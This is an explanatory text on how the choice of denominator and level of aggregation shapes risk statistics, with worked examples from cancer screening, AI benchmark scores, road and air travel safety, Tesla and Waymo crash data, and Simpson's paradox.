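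People in these experiments have to calculate the answer, but most presenters don't need to ask that of their readers. A company that knows the base rate can print "of 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill". The base rate has to fit the people being tested. A woman who sees a doctor because she has found a lump is more likely to have cancer than a woman at a routine screening, so a positive result is more likely to be correct for her.

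### Share of cases and risk within a group

A test that is "90% sensitive" detects 90% of the people who are ill. Readers who take this as the chance that someone who tests positive is ill are confusing two different percentages. They can easily make the same mistake when a presenter reports what share of cases belong to a group, by reading it as the risk within that group.

Imagine a town of 10,000 people during an epidemic, in which 90% of residents have had a vaccine.

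| | Residents | Admitted to hospital | Risk of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Unvaccinated | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A newspaper could accurately report that 64% of the hospital's patients were vaccinated, since 90 of the 140 were. Vaccinated residents had a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated ones, and filled most of the beds only because they made up most of the town. Some readers who saw only the 64% would conclude that the vaccine does not work, or even that it makes people ill.

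Including the share of all residents who are vaccinated, about 90%, would prevent most of the misreading. If the vaccine did nothing, about 90% of patients would be vaccinated too, so 64% is evidence in its favour. The table could still mislead if vaccinated residents were older than unvaccinated ones, because totals can hide differences between age groups.

The swap can also make a group look dangerous. Weber and colleagues use an invented population of 100,000 people in which 10 are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 people who are not addicted. "Every addict has needle marks" is true, but only 5% of the people with needle marks are addicts. An employer who searched job applicants' arms for marks would wrongly suspect 19 people for every addict found.

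The share of cases is useful for other purposes. A hospital manager who wants to know which patients occupy the beds needs the 64%, and the risk within each group would be of little use without the group's size.

### Survival rates and mortality rates

The choice of denominator in cancer statistics has misled many doctors. A five-year survival rate divides the number of patients alive five years after diagnosis by the number diagnosed. A mortality rate divides the number of deaths from the cancer over some period by the number of people in the whole population, diagnosed or not. Screening changes who receives a diagnosis and when, so it can raise the survival rate without postponing any deaths.

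*Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) explains two ways this happens. The simpler one is lead time. If a group of patients are all diagnosed at 67, after noticing symptoms, and all die at 70, their five-year survival rate is 0%. If screening had found every cancer at 60 and the patients had still died at 70, the rate would have been 100%, even though they would have lived no longer and would have known about their cancer for seven more years.

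Overdiagnosis, in which screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm, can also raise the survival rate without preventing any deaths. Suppose that 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 of them are alive five years after diagnosis, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then finds another 2,000 people with cancers that will not progress, all of whom survive. Now 2,400 of 3,000 patients are alive after five years, so the survival rate has doubled to 80% even though the same 600 people have died.

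A rise in the survival rate does little to show whether a screening test saves lives. An effective test will usually raise the rate, but a useless one can raise it just as much. A fall in mortality in a randomised trial is better evidence, because the trial counts every death in both groups, whatever the date of diagnosis.

Wegwarth and colleagues tested whether doctors knew this by surveying 412 primary care physicians in the United States. Each physician considered two imaginary screening tests, in random order. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. The researchers took both sets of figures from real data on prostate cancer but did not tell the physicians which cancer it was.

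| Physicians' response | Test with survival figures | Test with mortality figures |
|---|---|---|
| Would definitely recommend it | 69% | 23% |
| Would definitely or probably recommend it | 95% | 70% |
| Called the benefit large or very large, among those who thought it saved lives | 83% | 28% |

The paper's abstract compares the 69% with the 23%, a ratio of 3 to 1. Including the physicians who would "probably" recommend each test lowers the ratio to about 1.4 to 1. Both comparisons are accurate, and both show a preference for the test with the weaker evidence.

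The physicians' estimates help explain the preference. Among those who thought the survival figures showed lives saved, nearly half put the benefit at 300 to 310 fewer deaths per 1,000 people screened, apparently by subtracting 68% from 99%. Their estimates were more than 700 times the reduction in the trial behind the figures, which was about 0.4 per 1,000. Subtracting the rates would have been correct for a trial of a treatment, in which every patient is followed from the same starting point and the survival and death rates add up to 100%.

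When asked directly what proves that screening saves lives, 76% of the physicians chose better survival rates, 81% chose lower mortality in a randomised trial, and 47% chose the fact that screening finds more cancers. In the mortality scenario, they learned that screening raised diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000. That is about 47 extra diagnoses for each death prevented, which suggests substantial overdiagnosis, yet 62% said the increase made them more likely to recommend the test.

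A short explanation did not help much. After reading a note that better survival does not prove that screening saves lives, 29% of the physicians said they were more likely to recommend the test described with survival figures, and only 21% said they were less likely.

The survey was limited in that it used imaginary tests and its scenarios did not initially mention any harms. The two tests also differed in how large their numbers looked. A fall from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 is a relative reduction of 20%, and physicians might have been keener on the test with the mortality figures if they had read "20% fewer deaths". The direct questions do not have this problem, and physicians answered them just as poorly.

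### Large and small denominators

A presenter can also change how a risk looks without changing what is counted, by writing 2 in 10 as 20 in 100. People tend to see the version with larger numbers as more likely, which psychologists call ratio bias. In experiments by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), people could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, although this lowered their chance of winning from 10% to 7%.

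*How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes a study by Yamagishi (1997) in which people rated cancer as riskier after reading that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than after reading that it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second risk is nearly twice the first. They seem to have focused on the number of deaths and neglected the denominator, though the odd phrase "24.14 people" could have affected the ratings by itself.

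Bonner and Newell found a similar effect with time. They asked 48 students to rate the risk of causes of death in two sessions a week apart, once using daily figures and once using roughly equivalent yearly figures. "36,500 people die from cancer every year" seemed riskier than "100 people die every day". But the average difference across all causes was only 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 25, and 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures.

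The evidence for ratio bias in health information is weaker than these examples suggest. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed research published up to 2020 and rated the evidence on changing the denominator as insufficient because the findings conflict. Yamagishi's experiments found that the denominator affected how people felt about a risk. Only one of five other comparisons found a difference in how likely people thought an event was. Another study found that larger denominators increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones. Switching from "per 100" to "per 10,000" may therefore make a risk look larger, but the effect is not reliable.

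The evidence on "1 in X" is much better. Ancker and colleagues rate as strong the evidence that people see a chance of 1 in 10 as greater than 10 in 100 or 10%. The effect appeared in 16 of the 22 findings they considered. Ratio bias would predict the reverse, since 10 in 100 has the larger numbers, so larger numbers don't reliably make a risk look greater.

It is less clear whether "1 in X" changes what people do. Ancker and colleagues identified only three usable findings on intentions, two of which showed an effect, and rated that evidence as moderate. Pighin (2023) wrote that there was still no empirical evidence on how the format influences people's actual choices.

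*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* compared four formats for the same risk. The risk seemed smallest as a percentage, and seemed 11 points larger as "x in 100", 13 points larger as "x in 1,000" and 30 points larger as "1 in x". Multiplying the denominator by ten, from 100 to 1,000, thus added only 2 points. The 11-point gap between percentages and "x in 100" is harder to reconcile with the review, which found strong evidence that a risk seems equally likely in those two formats.

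*Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues) calls the "1 in X" effect small but consistent, and advises against the format in material meant to be neutral. The format also makes comparisons awkward, because 1 in 50 is a larger risk than 1 in 100 but has a smaller denominator. The paper recommends using the same denominator throughout, as in 2 in 100 and 1 in 100. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that people calculate more accurately when denominators match.

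Omitting the denominator can do more harm than choosing an odd one. *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision* (Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan in April 2023 in which most participants overestimated their risk of infection and death. Participants lowered these estimates when they saw recent infection statistics as percentages, but not when they saw them as raw numbers.

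Readers may assume the wrong denominator for a percentage, as many did with the 30% chance of rain. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem" and thinks that 30% of her sexual encounters will go badly. Saying "Of 100 people who take this drug" would make the meaning clear. With accident rates, the presenter must also choose whether to give them per mile, per trip or per hour.

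### AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare AI models, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. That percentage depends on which tasks the denominator includes. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 54 of them correctly, and declines the other 40, its developer can report 90% of the questions it answered or 54% of all questions. The 90% is more useful to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, while the 54% is more useful to someone who needs the tasks completed.

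When OpenAI announced its GPT-4.1 model in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. It had left out 23 problems because their solutions would not run on its computers, so the denominator was 477. OpenAI disclosed this and said the score would be 52.1% if those 23 counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%.

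Leaving out tasks that cannot run is defensible, since they provide no information about the model. But the omission matters in a close comparison, because a rival tested on all 500 problems could score 53% and wrongly appear to be behind. When Anthropic announced its Claude 4 models the following month, it reported scores on all 500 problems and noted that OpenAI's covered only 477.

The number of attempts usually makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

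| What the developer reports for the same model | Score |
|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 30% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 83% |
| Success on all five attempts | 0.2% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If a model solved half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solved the other half, its average success rate would still be 30%, but it would solve only 49% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Readers therefore cannot reliably convert a score for one number of attempts into a score for another. A table that compares one model's 83% from five attempts with another's 40% from one attempt may rank them in the wrong order.

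The appropriate score depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let the model try five times and keep the proof that passes, so the 83% fairly describes what the model offers. A patient who asks a medical question once and cannot check the reply should expect a 30% chance of a correct answer.

Some developers report a score that falls between these cases, in which the model makes several attempts and a program picks one to submit without seeing the answers. Anthropic's announcement gave Claude Sonnet 4 two separately labelled scores on the programming problems, 72.7% under its standard method and 80.2% with this kind of selection. The higher score is genuine, but a customer would get it only by paying for the extra attempts and having a similar way to choose among them.

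## Safety per mile, per trip and per hour

An accident rate divides the number of crashes, injuries or deaths by the amount of exposure, measured in units such as miles, trips or hours of travel. Two presenters can use the same death counts and disagree about the safest way to travel because one divides by distance and the other by time.

Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012) compared the safety of walking, cycling and driving in England from 2007 to 2009 in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*. They took deaths from mortality records and distances from a national survey of week-long travel diaries, then used average speeds to convert distance into time. These are the results for men.

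| Mode | Deaths per billion km | Average speed (km per hour) | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 61 | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| Cycling | 37 | 12.2 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 39 | 0.15 |

Multiplying deaths per kilometre by speed gives deaths per hour. For walking, 61 × 4.2 is 256 deaths per billion hours, or 0.26 per million. Walking is 16 times as dangerous as driving per kilometre but only 1.7 times as dangerous per hour, because a walker needs more than nine hours to go as far as a driver goes in one. The most dangerous mode is walking by distance but cycling by time.

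Counting deaths per trip can change the order again. Mindell and colleagues cite an American study of people aged 15 to 24, which covered only crashes involving motor vehicles. It found 12.4 deaths per 100 million trips on foot, 21.3 by motor vehicle and 30.9 by bicycle. Walking had the lowest rate, presumably because most walks are short. These figures can't be compared directly with the English ones because the country and age group differ.

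In *Revisiting exposure*, McAndrews, Beyer and colleagues (2013) used hospital and police records from Wisconsin to compare injury risk per trip, per minute and per mile. After adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, they found that walking and cycling were moderately riskier than travelling by motor vehicle per trip and per minute, but much riskier per mile. Black and Native American travellers faced a higher risk than white travellers on all three measures.

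Most fatal airline accidents happen around take-off and landing, so a passenger's risk depends more on the number of flights than on their length. Suppose, to simplify, that every flight carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death, whatever the distance. A 500 km flight then has a rate of 0.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, and a 5,000 km flight has a rate of 0.02. An airline that switched from 500 km routes to 5,000 km routes could report a tenfold improvement per kilometre without making any flight safer.

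### Which unit answers which question

Someone choosing how to make a particular journey needs to know the risk of that journey. For road travel, this is the rate per kilometre multiplied by the distance. At the English average for men, a 10 km drive carries a risk of 38 in a billion, less than the 100 in a billion of the imaginary flight. But a 10 km drive is not an alternative to a 5,000 km flight, and a 500 km drive at the same average rate would carry a risk of 1,900 in a billion.

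The rate should also match the type of road and the traveller's age. Motorways are about ten times safer per kilometre than other roads, so the average rate for driving understates the danger of a short trip across town. Among men aged 17 to 20, Mindell and colleagues found 1.3 deaths per million hours of driving and 0.24 per million hours of cycling, although the cycling figure is based on only ten deaths. Among men over 70, cycling was much more dangerous than driving.

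Mindell and colleagues prefer per-hour rates for general comparisons between modes. In surveys from many countries, people travel for about an hour a day whatever mode they use, so somebody who gives up a car will probably shop nearby instead of walking 10 km to the old supermarket. This is a good argument when people can change their destinations, as they can when planners redesign a town, but it doesn't apply to a commuter whose office stays where it is.

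An insurer sells cover by the year, so it needs the expected claims per vehicle per year. A car that averages two crashes per million miles and covers 40,000 miles a year will average 0.08 crashes a year, four times as many as a car with twice the crash rate per mile that covers only 5,000 miles. A regulator overseeing a whole industry needs the total harm, and also the harm per passenger-kilometre if it wants to compare that harm with the travel the public gets in return. For airlines it would also want the rate per flight, which follows the hazard more closely.

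Researchers have used many other denominators. *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management* lists population, the number of vehicles, the price of petrol and the unemployment rate. Deaths per head of population measure the size of a public health problem, but they are a poor guide to the danger of cycling, because a country where hardly anybody cycles will have few cycling deaths even if its roads are dangerous.

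The unit can affect how whole groups of people are treated. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) compared the fatal crash risk of American drivers aged 70 and over with that of drivers in their sixties.

| Exposure unit | Relative risk, men | Relative risk, women |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Minutes | 1.44 | 1.64 |
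| Minutes per mile × trips | 1.09 | 1.22 |

Older drivers look worst per mile, probably because they make short trips on town roads, where each mile contains more junctions. Rolison and Moutari propose the measure in the last row to correct for this, and conclude that risk rises only slightly with age. Oddly, though, a driver who doubled the length of every trip at the same speed would have no more exposure under this measure, because the minutes per mile and the number of trips would stay the same. The table supports the claim that mileage exaggerates older drivers' risk better than it supports 9% or 22% as the true increase.

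### What the numerator includes

The choice of which injuries to count also affects these rates. According to Mindell and colleagues, official English studies of hospital data counted cyclists who fell off their bicycles but not pedestrians who fell over in the street. When both kinds of fall were included, men had almost the same rate of hospital admissions for walking (2,448 per billion kilometres) as for cycling (2,395). Leaving out pedestrians' falls would have reduced the walking figure to about 770 and made cycling look three times as dangerous.

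Death rates for one group of travellers also leave out other people killed in their crashes. In the three years of the English study, nearly 1,000 passengers and other road users died in crashes involving a male driver aged 17 to 20. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles* describes a later British comparison in which cyclists were more likely than drivers to die per hour of travel, but driving led to more deaths per hour than cycling when the researchers included other people's deaths. A parent worried about a teenager's own safety could reasonably count only deaths among the travellers themselves, while a government trying to reduce road deaths could reasonably count everyone killed.

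### Tesla's Autopilot and road type

Comparing cars by crashes per mile can mislead because some miles are much safer than others. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. It also published rates for Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Between July 2018 and March 2021, the crash rate per mile was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

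Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted these rates for road type. In a study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manually driven miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In data on ordinary American drivers, there were 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways, and 28% of miles were on freeways. Goodall used these figures to estimate what each Tesla rate would have been if 28% of the miles had been on freeways.

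In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is its rate on freeways, then:

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* = 22.3

With 28% of miles on freeways, the overall rate would be:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3 ≈ 38.6

The same calculation raises the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Across all eleven quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot's adjusted rate is higher than the manual rate in two of them.

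Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers. Adjusting for this difference raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. This affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars, but not the 10% gap between Autopilot and manual driving, because the adjustment used the same ages for both.

The 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, whereas Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. In the data on ordinary drivers, airbag crashes were about equally common per mile on freeways and elsewhere, which would leave Autopilot's advantage intact, but the data included only about nine such crashes. Tesla's later reports imply that serious crashes are about three times as common off the highway. Replacing 2.01 with three in Goodall's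 formula gives Autopilot a crash rate about 20% higher than manual driving. The study therefore shows that the 43% was not a fair estimate of Autopilot's effect, but it does not establish what the effect was.

### Comparison groups in Tesla's 2025 report

In November 2025 Tesla published a report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives on highways and city streets but needs a supervising driver. The report separated highways from other roads and claimed seven times fewer major collisions. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) recalculated the benefit for highways in North America.

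| Cars | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD | 8.9 million | 0.11 |
| Teslas under manual control, with active safety features | 5 million | 0.20 |
| US average | 1.5 million | 0.67 |

FSD comes out as 5.9 times safer than the average car (8.9 divided by 1.5) and 1.8 times safer than a manually driven Tesla (8.9 divided by 5). The 5.9 figure includes the benefit of having a newer car, because the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. The 1.8 figure is the relevant one for a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on.

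Reporting miles per collision also makes FSD's contribution look larger. Going from the average car to a manual Tesla adds 3.5 million miles between collisions, and switching on FSD adds another 3.9 million. In collisions per million miles, the first change is a drop of 0.47 and the second a drop of only 0.09. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recommends crashes per mile for this reason. In its example, adding 250,000 miles between crashes can mean 25% or 50% fewer crashes, depending on the starting point.

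Tesla defends its method by calling the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, because the same equipment records every crash. It presents the national average as a supplementary estimate, based on federal data about crashes serious enough for a vehicle to need towing, and concedes that differences in reporting could push that average up or down. This reasonably justifies publishing both comparisons, but it supports using the within-fleet figure of 1.8 as the headline rather than 5.9.

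Even the 1.8 figure may be wrong. Koopman argues that drivers probably use FSD on easier miles, and that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

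Newer figures have the same gap between comparison groups. According to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese technology report from July, American Teslas travelled 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million under manual control, a ratio of 2.5. IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026) gives the collision rate with driver assistance as an eighth of the US average, though perhaps for a different period. Tesla was claiming by June that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

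The mix of roads is also changing. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If collisions per mile are three times as common off highways, that change would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% even if the software drove exactly as before.

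### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so their crash rate does not depend on when a driver chooses to switch the system on. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared them with human drivers. The two crash counts were hard to match because, until June 2025, American companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. One reported incident was an automated car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

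| Stage of filtering | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo vehicles with no human driver | 64 |

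Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

That interval does not cover uncertainty about which crashes to count. Teoh and colleagues included 39 crashes that they thought a person might or might not have reported. Without those, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymos. A critic could divide all 372 by the same mileage and get 7.4 per million miles, about 80% higher than the human rate. Each number would be accurate, but the comparison would be poor because it would count even minor Waymo crashes while counting only the human crashes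 reported to the police.

The results also varied by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's result means very little because two crashes in about half a million miles are consistent with anything from a rate 87% below the human one to one nearly four times as high. In Phoenix, drivers must report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in the other cities, which may inflate the human rate there. Waymo and human drivers also drove different shares of their miles in each city, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage still gives a reduction of 67%.

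Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This biases the comparison for a passenger who wants to know how safe the ride is, but a city counting injuries on its streets can reasonably include the benefit of empty cars.

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any company other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered enough mileage data. The researchers found 41 comparable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023. If those cars had driven 10 million miles, their crash rate would match the human rate, and if they had driven 40 million, it would be about a quarter of the human rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles'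 blind spot* calls mileage the "critical denominator". IIHS wants the government to require companies to report it, and Waymo supports more robust reporting.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its taxis had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its taxis use. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study covering the first 56.7 million miles, matched vehicles, roads and locations in the same way.

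Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The county average is 3. If the taxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. Crash rates vary by location on freeways too. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), another Waymo study, found 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities.

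The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look far worse than it was. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

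Dividing the institute's human injury rates by 0.68 makes the same allowance and shows where the two benchmarks differ. All rates here are in injury crashes per million miles.

| City | IIHS human rate | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

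Unreported crashes seem to explain the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but they explain little of it in San Francisco. The institute used the entire urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the places where its taxis drive, which in the years the institute studied were mostly in the dense city. The institute's 35% reduction for San Francisco therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage, although Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the regional rate and deserves an independent check.

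The comparison group has much less effect on Waymo's results than on Tesla's. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The choice of benchmark affects Waymo's count of people spared injury more than it affects the percentage reduction. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person per crash. The 841 is the difference between the roughly 1,020 injury crashes expected under the benchmark and the 180 or so that happened. San Francisco accounts for nearly 500 of the 841. Replacing that city's benchmark of 6.71 with the regional 1.87 would cut the number of crashes avoided from 841 to about 440, while the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 71%.

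## Simpson's paradox and the level of aggregation

Splitting Waymo's crash record by city changed the size of its advantage over human drivers but not the overall conclusion. Splitting a total can also reverse the conclusion. One treatment can do better than another among patients with mild disease and among those with severe disease, yet worse among all patients together. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had reported similar effects about fifty years earlier.

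In Simpson's own medical example, the treatment's advantage disappeared, but did not reverse, when the data for men and women were combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, 61% of treated men recovered, compared with 57% of untreated men. Among women, the figures were 44% and 40%.

### Kidney stones

The best-known medical reversal comes from a British study, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy is keyhole surgery to remove kidney stones. A treatment counted as a success if the patient's stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) breaks down the results by stone size.

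| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery has a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 75% of the open surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery, which carries more risk of complications, except when the stones were very large.

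Each total is the average of the two success rates above it, weighted by the shares of patients with small and large stones.

Open surgery: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%

Keyhole surgery: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

To state the condition for a reversal, let *w* be the share of open surgery patients with small stones and *v* the share of keyhole patients with small stones. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be open surgery's success rates for small and large stones, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the keyhole rates. Keyhole surgery loses in both groups but wins overall when:

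(*v* − *w*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂) > *w*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *w*)(*a*₂ − *b*₂)

The left side is the advantage keyhole surgery gets from having easier patients, which is 0.523 × 17.9, or 9.4 percentage points. The right side is open surgery's average advantage when both methods treat the same mix of stones, which is 4.8 points. The difference, 4.6 points, is the gap between the two overall success rates. If both methods had treated the same mix, or if stone size made no difference to success, the left side would be zero and no reversal could happen.

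*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies a quicker check, which resembles Cornfield's argument about smoking and hidden traits. Grouping patients by a trait, such as stone size, can reverse the result only if the trait is more strongly associated with success than the choice of treatment is. Small stones had a success rate 16 percentage points higher than large ones, while the two treatments differed by only 5 points, so a reversal was possible. Passing the check does not guarantee a reversal, since the two treatments might have similar patients.

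A fairer comparison gives both methods the same mix of small and large stones. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, open surgery would succeed in 83% of cases and keyhole surgery in 78%. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the data this way and also finds open surgery more successful. Bottou points out that this assumes a given patient's chance of success with a given procedure stays the same when doctors change how they choose between procedures.

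That is a reasonable assumption, but the result is a weak argument for open surgery, which cost £3,500 a patient, compared with £1,861 for keyhole surgery. A third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves, succeeded in 92% of cases and cost £1,789, though the 92% is also an overall rate and may partly reflect easier cases. The differences in success rates between open and keyhole surgery are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

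### Common causes and consequences

The more detailed table is not always the right one. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why with an invented trial of 80 patients.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

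Suppose that group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often whether or not they take the drug, and they are also more likely to take it. Sex is therefore a common cause of treatment and recovery, as stone size was, so the right comparison is within each sex. The drug does harm, because it would lower the recovery rate in this half-male population from 50% if nobody took it to 40% if everyone did.

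Now suppose that group 1 is patients who had low blood pressure after the trial and group 2 is patients who had high blood pressure. The drug helps people by lowering their blood pressure, so 30 of the 40 people who took it ended up in group 1, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not. Comparing only people with the same final blood pressure would ignore this benefit. If the treated and untreated patients were alike at the start, the totals give the correct comparison, and the drug raises recovery from 40% to 50%.

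The numbers are the same in both stories, so no calculation from the table alone can show whether to take the drug. Pearl's rule is to adjust for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, but not for a consequence of the treatment when the aim is to measure its total effect. Holding blood pressure constant might make sense for a different question, such as whether the drug has side effects unrelated to blood pressure.

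The rule also explains why a reversal seems impossible. Pearl cites a theorem that an action that makes recovery more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, as long as the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. A drug cannot change how many patients are men, so it cannot harm both sexes and help people in general. But it can change how many patients have low blood pressure, so the theorem does not rule out a reversal when patients are grouped by their blood pressure after treatment.

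Pearl takes people's surprise at a reversal as proof that they interpret percentages as cause and effect. This is plausible, but it applies only to people who have seen both the total and the subgroup figures, because a reader who sees only the total can't notice the reversal.

### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) investigated whether this gap came from discrimination. Each department chose its own students, so they compared men's and women's admission rates within departments. People who retell the story often add that somebody sued the university, but the lawsuit seems to be a legend.

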